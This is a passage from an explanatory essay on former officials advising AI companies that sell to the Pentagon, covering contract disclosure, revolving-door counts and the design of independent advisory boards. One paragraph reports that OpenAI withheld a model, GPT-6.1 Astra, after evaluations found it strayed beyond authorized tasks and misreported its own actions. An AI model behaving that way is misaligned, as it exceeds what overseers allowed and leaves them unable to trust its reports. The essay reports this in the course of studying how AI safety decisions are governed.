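| The Pentagon may not track Americans with purchased data | Two clauses that OpenAI quoted | Whether the contract defines "surveillance" or "tracking", and how |
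| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA may not use the service | OpenAI's statement that the Pentagon "affirmed" this | Whether the contract includes it |
| OpenAI controls its own safeguards | The heading "System Oversight", which may concern this | Everything under that heading |
| OpenAI's engineers stay involved | A clause about placing engineers with military units | Whether they can see or stop a particular use |
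| OpenAI rejected the phrase "minimal refusal rates" | A document with the phrase, and denials from both sides | The final wording of that section |

The missing definitions could let the Pentagon get around the clauses on surveillance. Mowshowitz quoted Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, imagining how a Pentagon lawyer might do it. Surveillance law defines the word narrowly, as intercepting communications, so the lawyer might argue that analyzing purchased data doesn't count. The lawyer might also argue that a single search for everyone who had a certain phone near a Tulsa street on one day isn't "tracking" or "monitoring", because it doesn't continue over time. Carson isn't a neutral critic, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but OpenAI could answer him by publishing the definitions.

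The status of the published wording was unclear at first. The day after OpenAI announced its surveillance amendment, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the language but not formally signed it.

The document with "minimal refusal rates" is even harder to assess. The version that OpenAI signed on February 27 has a section with the same heading, but the Pentagon blacked out all the text below it. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the correct document would follow but gave no date, and OpenAI didn't supply the full contract either. The denials may well be true, but readers can't verify them.

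Mulligan, the former Army official at OpenAI, handled many of the public's questions. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), she promised a fuller explanation of the relevant terms, then told one questioner, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you."

Mulligan also gave at least one wrong answer. Asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyze commercially available data at scale, she replied that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". A declassified intelligence report from 2022 describes the Defense Department collecting such data, and the Pentagon had earlier told a senator that its lawyers approved of the practice. One mistaken post doesn't show that she meant to mislead anyone. But readers may give extra weight to a former official's account of what the government can do, so her errors could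 mislead more people than an engineer's would.

None of this shows that former officials made OpenAI more secretive. Anthropic hasn't published its Pentagon contract either, and neither Google nor xAI answered The Intercept's questions about theirs. All four companies had the same customer, and a company with no former officials would have had to follow the same classification rules. OpenAI also had an obvious commercial reason to quote the clauses that made it look careful.

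A lawsuit can reveal more than a company's own statements. In March, drawing on public and private sources, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's classified model had filters that could refuse requests and that its engineers could monitor queries. The undisputed facts in Judge Lin's August order contradicted both claims. Mowshowitz was unusually well informed but had apparently misunderstood the main safeguards, and the public learned the facts only because Anthropic went to court.

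### Telling the government but not the public

AI companies have agreed to tell the Pentagon much more than they tell everyone else. Under the 2025 agreements, all four companies were to brief it on their models' performance and run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to predict the dangers of future models. In return, they could receive briefings on military operations and plans. The Intercept also found that the companies were to comment on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting AI, and so would be advising a customer on how to use their own products.

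A former official could increase a company's private disclosures to the government, because he may have a security clearance and know which office to tell about a problem. The company might then tell the government about a dangerous capability early without telling the public. That could be the right choice if the details would help an attacker.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, sees a conflict of interest in letting companies forecast the risks of their own products. She told The Intercept that their forecasts so far have included little evidence and emphasized risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She prefers independent assessments. Her objection is stronger when officials can't test a model themselves, because they have little to compare the company's forecast with.

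### Counting former officials at defense contractors

No one has a complete list of the former officials who work for AI companies, and the longer record of defense contractors shows why making one would be difficult. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has twice counted the former officials working for those contractors. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that wants tighter rules, has kept its own count. POGO's *Brass Parachutes* and *The Pentagon’s Revolving Door Keeps Spinning* give its results and summarize GAO's. Senator Elizabeth Warren published another count, *Pentagon Alchemy*, in 2023.

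| Count | Companies | Whom it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2008 | 52 contractors | Former senior and acquisition officials employed in 2006 | 2,435 people |
| POGO, 2018 | Top 20 contractors | Former officials, officers, members of Congress and senior staff working as lobbyists, directors or executives | 645 instances |
| GAO, 2021 | 14 contractors | Senior and acquisition officials hired from 2014 to 2019 | More than 1,700 people |
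| POGO, 2021 | Defense companies, consultancies and lobbying firms | High-ranking officials who left the Pentagon that year | 36 people, 46 instances |
| Warren, 2023 | Top 20 contractors | Much the same groups as POGO in 2018 | 672 instances |

These totals differ mainly because POGO and GAO counted different things. A retired general who joins a lobbying firm and represents five large contractors would add five to POGO's 645, but probably nothing to GAO's totals, because no contractor employs him. A contracting officer who becomes a project manager at Lockheed Martin would add one to GAO's total and nothing to the 645, because she is neither a lobbyist nor an executive. Nearly 90% of the 645 instances were lobbyists, so we can learn little from that number about people who advise engineers or managers.

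Counts of former officials also depend on the sources used. GAO had tax records as well as answers from contractors, and it found "significant under-reporting" of former officials. POGO relied on public sources such as press releases, news stories and social media, so it could easily miss people whom companies hired quietly.

The counts are also poor evidence of a trend. GAO's first total averages about 47 people per contractor and its second more than 120, but the second covered a much smaller group of major companies. POGO and Warren used similar methods, so their totals are easier to compare, and they differ by only 4%.

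People who advise behind the scenes are the hardest to count. Lobbyists must disclose their clients and the agencies they contact, but consultants don't have to. WestExec Advisors, which Antony Blinken co-founded before he became secretary of state, had Boeing as a client, but this became public only in 2021. POGO says such ties usually become public when a consultant seeks a government job. An AI company could hire a consulting firm that employs many former officials without naming any of them.

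The government holds some of the missing information. A contractor may not pay certain former Pentagon officials during their first two years out of office unless they have obtained a written ethics opinion. Congress ordered the Pentagon to keep these opinions in a database, but POGO reported that the Pentagon had never made the database public and that the department's inspector general had found it incomplete. If Driscoll needed such an opinion before joining OpenAI, it would probably explain what he may and may not do there.

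Officials can also negotiate for new jobs while in office without the public knowing. Heidi Grant, who ran the agency that handles foreign arms sales, told the Pentagon by July 29, 2021 that she was negotiating with Boeing. According to POGO, she publicly praised Boeing's F-15 fighters during the negotiations, and she joined the company a day after leaving government. Her audience did not know about this conflict of interest, although her superiors did.

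POGO's database can also miss AI companies because its counting rule was designed for arms makers. It covers companies that receive at least $10 million a year from the Pentagon, and the consultants and lobbyists who serve them. Nakasone joined OpenAI's board a year before the company's first large Pentagon agreement, so he might not have qualified for inclusion when he was appointed.

### What company filings leave out

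Public companies have to reveal more about their leaders. Before annual votes, they send shareholders a proxy statement describing their directors and executive officers. Eckstein and colleagues collected these statements from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for fiscal year 2024. They report on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that 495 of the 6,430 people listed, or 7.7%, had worked in government before taking their current jobs. Of the 500 companies, 298 had at least one such person.

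Of the 495 former officials, 83 came from the military, more than from any other part of government, and 65 came from the Federal Reserve. Most became directors. Only 128 worked in the sector they had dealt with in government. Many companies must therefore have wanted something other than direct knowledge of their industry.

These figures are a fairly reliable count of directors and top executives, but the study omits outside advisers because proxy statements don't list them. If OpenAI and Anthropic had filed such statements, OpenAI's would list Nakasone as a director. Driscoll and Mulligan would appear only if OpenAI classed them as executive officers. Anthropic's council members could be missing.

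### What AI companies publish about their advisers

Anthropic announced the names and backgrounds of its council members. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish what outside advisers earn, whether they own shares in the company, who else pays them, when they recuse themselves or what they recommend. Anthropic says that its trustees, who include the council member Richard Fontaine, have no financial stake in the company. It doesn't appear to have said the same of the rest of the council.

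Without these facts, an outsider can't tell a disinterested adviser from one with a conflict. Suppose a council member also advises a drone maker and urges Anthropic to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. The company might know about the other job and discount his advice or ask him to leave the room, but the public would see only his name and old title. Experiments suggest that disclosing a conflict can make advice worse when the adviser can't avoid the conflict, but they concern disclosure to the person receiving the advice, not to outsiders judging how well a company handled the conflict.

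On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company submits before selling shares to the public. Securities rules require such filings to describe the pay and shareholdings of directors and top executives, and any large transactions between them and the company. The rules don't require this for outside advisers unless they fall into another category, such as major shareholders. Going public will therefore make Anthropic reveal more about its directors, but not necessarily about its council.

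The filing helps outsiders judge how much power the trustees have. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely control the company through a special share, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Fontaine's vote as a trustee may therefore matter less than the trust's role in choosing directors suggests, at least until enough founders leave.

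Mowshowitz also thought the filing played down the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He noted that it mentions existential risk only briefly. A company trying to sell shares has reason to sound ordinary, whether or not former officials advise it.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't appear to require AI companies to publish their advisers' pay, shares, other clients, recusals or advice. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements. SB 53 also requires the framework to cover internal governance, so a company might mention an advisory council there if the council had a formal part in safety decisions.

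The public learned more about at least one of Anthropic's advisers, Rishi Sunak, from Britain's appointments committee than from the company, though the committee's letter did not cover what he later advised Anthropic to do.

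## Designing an advisory board that keeps expertise and limits capture

An adviser's published recommendations are worth reading only if the adviser was free to recommend something the company didn't want to hear. The company largely determines that freedom in advance, when it decides the board's purpose, who can dismiss its members and whether managers must respond to them.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) give a detailed guide to these choices in *How to design an AI ethics board*. They define an ethics board as any group intended to make an organization behave ethically, which could include a council of retired generals. They suggest six possible jobs for the board, none of which involves finding customers: advising the directors, overseeing releases, helping with risk assessments, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its principles and hearing from whistleblowers. Their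 advice is based on reasoning and a few well-known examples, and no one appears to have measured whether one design leads to safer AI systems than another.

### Six boards and their powers

| Board | Members | Formal power | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon's AI ethics board, 2018–2022 | 11, including former police chiefs | Advice | Axon kept face recognition off its body cameras; nine members later resigned over armed drones |
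| Google's external advisory council, 2019 | 8, including a former deputy secretary of state | Advice | Google closed it after about a week |
| Clearview AI's advisory board, from 2021 | Former police, counterterrorism and defense officials, among others | Advice | No publicly known objection to a use |
| Meta's Oversight Board, from 2020 | 22 in 2023, including a former prime minister | Binding decisions on individual posts, advice on policy | Has overruled Meta on posts, but Meta changed major policies without it |
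| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, from 2024 | Directors, including Nakasone | Can stop a release | No publicly known use of that power |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, from 2023 | 4 trustees and an empty seat in October 2026 | Elects most of the directors | Its directors briefly formed a majority in 2026 |

Axon makes Tasers and police body cameras. In June 2019 its advisory board, which included former officials, AI researchers and civil liberties experts, recommended against putting face recognition on the cameras because the technology wasn't reliable enough. Axon agreed not to sell it. This is probably the clearest case of outside advisers persuading a company to keep an AI product off the market. Axon wasn't selling such a product yet, so it gave up little at first. The commitment didn't last, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras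 that check faces against a watch list.

The board lost its influence in 2022. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans to put Taser-equipped drones in schools. It had not consulted the board about schools, and a majority of members had voted weeks earlier against even a small trial with police. Nine of the eleven members resigned. Axon paused the project at around the same time, so the threat of resignations may have worked, but members could carry it out only once. According to Schuett and colleagues, the council that replaced the board reviews a limited number of products.

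Google's council failed before it could give any advice. Its members included William Burns, the former deputy secretary of state, and Kay Coles James, a former head of the federal personnel office who ran the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against James, mainly over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, announced on Twitter that he would not serve. The episode shows that a company can ruin a board by choosing its first members carelessly, but it is not evidence about whether former officials give good advice.

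Clearview AI sells police a tool that identifies people from billions of photos it collected online. Its board included Raymond Kelly, a former New York police commissioner, and Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief. Another adviser, the former diplomat Lee Wolosky, spoke for the company about its offer of free help to Ukraine in 2022. The best-known limit on Clearview's sales came that year, when it settled a lawsuit by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States. The advisers may have recommended limits in private, but the public has no evidence of it.

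Meta's Oversight Board, whose leaders include former Danish prime minister Helle Thorning-Schmidt, can order the company to restore or remove a post on Facebook or Instagram. Schuett and colleagues described it as the only ethics board whose decisions bind a company in practice. But its binding power covers only individual posts. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking program and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticized the company for acting hastily.

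### OpenAI's committee and the Astra decision

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of directors, who have legal duties that outside advisers lack. Under OpenAI's policy, the committee can review decisions and demand reports from managers, and the board can reverse decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which compares the written safety policies of 12 AI companies, gives OpenAI 90% for this kind of oversight. The South Korean company Naver gets the same score, while nine of the 12 score 10% or less. These scores measure what a company has promised in writing, not what its directors do.

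The committee's power grew in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept its restructuring and agreed that the committee could require safety measures, up to halting a release. The committee had four members at the time, including Nakasone and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, so at least two former officials have served on the committee. Before the restructuring, OpenAI said that its independent directors held no shares in the company. It doesn't appear to publish a rule against committee members owning shares now.

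In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorized tasks and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

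Jain's explanation covers the test results but not who made the decision. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether the committee requested the decision, approved it or heard about it afterward. Astra is therefore good evidence that someone at OpenAI can stop a release over safety, but it isn't evidence that Nakasone or Christiano did so.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's trustees can't block a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's October filing explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They elect directors and receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. This notice gives them time to warn the directors they elected.

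Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who also sits on Anthropic's advisory council
- Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, who joined in June 2026
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October and belongs to JASON, a group that advises the government on national security

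Half of the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are former officials. According to Anthropic, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors "in consultation with" it, which gives the company some influence over the choice but not the final decision.

The trust has the right to elect a majority of the board, but it has not always had one. Kingston, a business ethics professor who follows the trust, says the majority began in April 2026, when the trustees elected Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Another director they had elected resigned in May. By early October, the trustees had left one of their seats empty, and loops counted three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the AI company's chief executive able to break a tie.

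The rules for overruling the trustees were also partly secret before Anthropic went public. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that shareholders could apparently override the trust on terms no outsider had seen. loops found no override mechanism in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

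Anthropic's board now has its own safety and risk committee, which it apparently lacked in late 2025. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who worked in the Trump White House. Liddell therefore already has the kind of duty that Boeing gave Giambastiani only after its crashes.

### The board's job

A board that looks for customers will find it awkward to reject one. Having separate people find customers and review harms makes biased recommendations less likely, because the reviewers don't depend on the sales they review. It also makes it harder for managers to present a sales adviser's enthusiasm as a safety review. Anthropic, for example, could keep its present council to find uses for Claude and create a group with different members to review harms.

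The reviewers would then know less about what customers need. They could make up for this by questioning the sales advisers, who would not have a vote. Schuett and colleagues add that staff may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect a board to catch their mistakes, so the company should make clear that a review doesn't replace their own work.

The cases of Axon and Clearview offer some support for separating the jobs. Both companies sold technology to police and recruited former police leaders, but only Axon told its advisers to look for ethical problems, and only Axon's advisers are known to have kept a product off the market. The companies also differed in other ways, however. For example, face recognition was Clearview's whole business, so its advisers could hardly have asked it to give that up. Sah's experiments also suggest that the job description matters, because disclosure reduced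 bias when advisers believed that clients came first.

### Appointing and removing members

If managers choose the advisers, they can pick people whose views they already know and replace anyone who objects. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a separate committee should choose the first members, who would then choose their successors. Removing a member should require a serious reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and more than a simple majority vote, and the company should never be able to remove someone over a decision.

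Meta used a separate committee to choose members, while Axon's directors appointed the first members of its board themselves. Axon's advisers still opposed the company, so a separate committee isn't always necessary. It probably matters most after the first serious disagreement. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. showed the danger in June 2025, when he dismissed all 17 members of the federal committee that recommends how to use vaccines and chose their replacements himself.

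Board members who choose one another can become insular and may keep recruiting from the same few institutions. Fixed terms reduce this risk, but they also remove people who have just learned how the company works. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms and can be reappointed twice.

### A balance of views

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most outside groups that advise the US government. It requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's work. Committees must generally meet in public and release their papers, but they can close meetings about classified subjects. The act doesn't apply to boards that advise companies.

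In 2020 a federal judge ruled that a presidential commission on policing had violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Its members all came from law enforcement, and it included no one from a civil rights group or the communities that police serve. The ruling is unusual because courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce the act's requirement that committees have a balanced membership. In a 1989 case about a food safety committee, the three appeals judges each answered that question differently.

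By this standard, Anthropic's council is balanced by party but not by point of view. None of its founding members' announced posts was at a civil liberties group or an AI testing laboratory. A wider mix would make members less likely to approve something just because they share a background, or to let one famous general go unchallenged. It could also bring in people who disagree about how far the military should use AI, and Krishna and Morgan's model suggests that a second biased expert helps only if the two experts disagree.

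A mixed board takes longer to reach a decision, and some members may lack a security clearance. Google's experience suggests that a company should seek balance by adding people who disagree about its products, rather than someone whose views offend much of its staff but have little to do with the board's work.

### Pay and shares

A modest fixed fee gives advisers little reason to please the company. Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, or about $15,000 in a year with two meetings. Members of Meta's board reportedly receive six-figure sums for part-time work. Higher pay encourages members to spend more time on the work, but it also gives them more to lose if they challenge the company.

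Shares are more dangerous because their value depends on the decisions under review. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, and the price closed at $88.91 on November 20, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). An adviser who had bought 10,000 shares at the offer price would have gained $59,100 by that close, about four times the yearly fee at Axon.

Some of the best evidence on how money affects advisers comes from the Food and Drug Administration, which asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs. Federal law generally bars members from working on matters that affect their own finances. The agency can waive the ban if it decides that its need for a member's expertise outweighs the risk from the conflict of interest.

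In a 2006 *JAMA* study, Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 FDA meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict of interest, but only about 1% of members stepped aside. Excluding the people with conflicts would usually have made the vote less favorable to the drug, but would not have changed the result at any meeting.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter found a more specific pattern in the votes of nearly 1,400 members between 1997 and 2011, which she published in the *Milbank Quarterly* in 2014:

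| Member's financial ties | Chance of voting for the drug's maker |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Only to the drug's maker | 63% |
| Seat on an advisory board of the drug's maker and of no competitor | 84% |

Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no such bias. The money may not have caused all of the difference, since drug companies probably prefer to hire doctors who already like their products. But a company that needs independent advice has the same problem whether its payments changed an adviser's opinion or it chose an adviser who already agreed with it.

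Choosing advisers who also work for competitors may not remove bias at AI companies. Two AI companies that sell to the Pentagon both gain if the military accepts more uses of AI, so an adviser paid by both could be neutral about which company wins a contract but still biased about whether it should be awarded at all. In the drug industry, a doctor's ties to competing companies may partly cancel out, because the approval of one company's drug can hurt another company.

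A board that banned shares and outside clients would lose some expertise. In a 2007 study for the FDA, the consulting firm Eastern Research Group found that advisory committee members with conflict-of-interest waivers tended to be more accomplished experts, and doubted that the agency could easily replace them. AI companies may find replacements more easily, since most retired officials don't own shares in the company when it first approaches them.

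Rewards can also come later. In *Science* in 2018, Charles Piller looked at 107 doctors who had voted on FDA committees and found that 40 later received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of drugs they had approved or from competing companies. A ban on payments should therefore continue for some time after a member leaves, like a cooling-off rule.

### Recusal

Some conflicts of interest are unavoidable. A retired general may have a son at a drone company, or may have started the program whose staff now want to buy the software. Recusal stops him from voting for his own interest and does little harm on a large board. On a small board, it may remove the only person who understands the subject. Schuett and colleagues point out that a single conflict also matters more on a small board.

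The FDA votes suggest that excluding people with conflicts rarely changes a result. But Lurie and colleagues could only subtract the conflicted members' votes, and couldn't tell how many other members they had persuaded during the discussion. The safer rule is to have conflicted experts answer factual questions, then leave before the others debate. The board keeps most of their knowledge this way, although they can still choose which facts to mention.

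### Access to information

Managers can control a board by choosing what it sees, even if they never lie to it. In 2021 Facebook's Oversight Board complained about cross-check, a program that gave posts by prominent users extra review before the company removed them. Facebook had told the board that the program affected only a small number of decisions, but leaked documents then showed that it covered millions of users. The board had more formal power than most, but that power didn't help it discover the program's scale.

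A board needs the right to see test results and early drafts, and to speak to engineers without their managers present. According to Schuett and colleagues, employees can get information more easily than outsiders but have less protection if they object. An external board can improve its access to information by sending members to project meetings. Microsoft's internal AI ethics committee similarly invites engineers to its working groups.

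This takes time, and two official meetings a year, which is what Axon's board had, would not be enough to examine several new models and the contracts for each. More access also increases the risk of leaks, and members who review classified work need clearances. Former officials often have an advantage here, which justifies including some of them but not limiting the board to them.

### Publication and a duty to answer

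Publishing advice makes it harder for a company to use a board as cover. If advisers object and managers proceed anyway, everyone can see it. Axon's board published reports on its work, so we know what it said about face recognition. No comparable record exists for Clearview's board.

Members may speak less frankly if they expect their doubts to become public. The board can avoid much of this problem by publishing its recommendation and the vote, but not who said what. A board that reviews military work would also have to leave out classified details, but it should say how much it has left out and why.

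A company can ignore advice even when it is public. When Meta's Oversight Board recommends a policy change, Meta must respond publicly within 60 days. It can refuse, but it must explain why, and reporters can compare the explanation with what it does next. This duty to respond takes some staff time, and it doesn't prevent harm if the company gives a weak answer. It also has no effect if the company never asks for advice, as happened with Axon's school drones. The duty should therefore start at the planning stage, with managers required to tell the board about each new use before they announce it.

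### Power to delay a release

Most advisory boards can only object, and managers in a hurry can proceed despite an objection. If the board can delay a release, they have to address its concern first. Schuett and colleagues argue that a contract could give an external board this power, perhaps while letting the company's directors overrule it by an equally large majority. The company could still break the contract, and the worst legal consequence would be having to pay damages.

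If the board delays a product, a competitor may release one first, and customers may have to wait for something useful, such as a better defense against hackers. Requiring too many votes for a delay may keep the board from ever acting, while requiring too few may hold up harmless products. A temporary delay is less risky than a permanent veto because it ends by itself even if it was a mistake.

There is very little evidence on whether this power makes AI safer. OpenAI's committee has it, but the public can't tell whether the committee has used it. Even an unused power might lead managers to fix problems early to avoid a fight. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, on a similar uncertainty about Anthropic. She expects the real test to come when serving the public becomes costly.

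### A design for a company that sells to the military

Suppose Alder, the imaginary company that sells image-recognition software to the Army, wants a board to review its military work. It could adopt these rules:

- **Job:** The board reviews possible harm to people outside Alder before each new military use, and has no part in sales. Alder's retired general can answer its questions but can't join it.
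- **Members:** There are seven: two other retired officers, a software tester, an expert on the laws of war, a civil liberties lawyer, a former inspector general, and a researcher who studies how people respond to automated warnings.
- **Appointment:** An outside committee chooses the first members, who choose their successors. Each serves one four-year term. Removal takes five votes from the other six members and proof of misconduct.
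- **Money:** Each member receives $60,000 a year. Members can't own shares in Alder or any defense contractor, or work for one, during their term and for two years afterward.
- **Information:** The board receives the first draft of each risk assessment and can talk to any engineer. All members have security clearances.
- **Delay:** Four votes can delay a release for up to 60 days. Alder's directors can end the delay early by a two-thirds vote if they give written reasons.
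- **Publication:** The board publishes its recommendations, except for classified details, and Alder must answer each one within 30 days.

Now the Army wants software that flags suspicious vehicles at night. Alder's draft relies on daylight tests, in which the software wrongly flagged 1% of civilian vehicles. One of the retired officers points out that soldiers would mostly use it in darkness and dust. The board asks for new tests, in which the error rate is 4%.

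If the software scans 5,000 civilian vehicles a night, it will raise 200 false alarms instead of 50. An analyst needs two minutes to check each one, so the work grows from 1 hour 40 minutes to 6 hours 40 minutes. The researcher on automated warnings expects tired analysts to start approving alarms without looking. The board votes five to two for a delay, with the other retired officer voting against it. Alder improves the software and releases it six weeks late, with a limit on how many alarms one analyst can receive.

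The officer's knowledge of night operations was essential, but his status wasn't, because the tests could have proved him wrong. The board's records would also let a reviewer with a security clearance check whether the advice changed the release. The members' fees come to $420,000 a year, about 2% of Alder's $20 million in Army sales. The six-week delay could cost more. Alder would lose about 12% of the yearly sales it expected from the night version, or roughly $120,000 for every $1 million.

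The most serious objection is that the Army could buy from Alder's competitor Birch, which has no such board and could deliver its own night version immediately, with the same 4% error rate. Civilians would then be no safer, and Alder would have less money and influence. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, Alder's directors might reasonably fear losing the Army as a customer altogether. An official could also ask why seven people chosen by a private committee should decide when soldiers receive a tool that the law allows.

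The design partly addresses this concern. The board can act only before delivery, so it can't interrupt a military operation, as Judge Katsas worried AI suppliers could. The Army has its own reasons to want software that works in the dark, and might accept a six-week delay to get it.

But that answer holds only when the customer wants the problem fixed. If the board objects to a use that works as intended, such as tracking Americans with location data an agency has bought, the Army gains nothing from waiting. If Alder refuses the work, Birch can take it the next day. Only a law or a purchasing rule that applied to both companies would prevent that.
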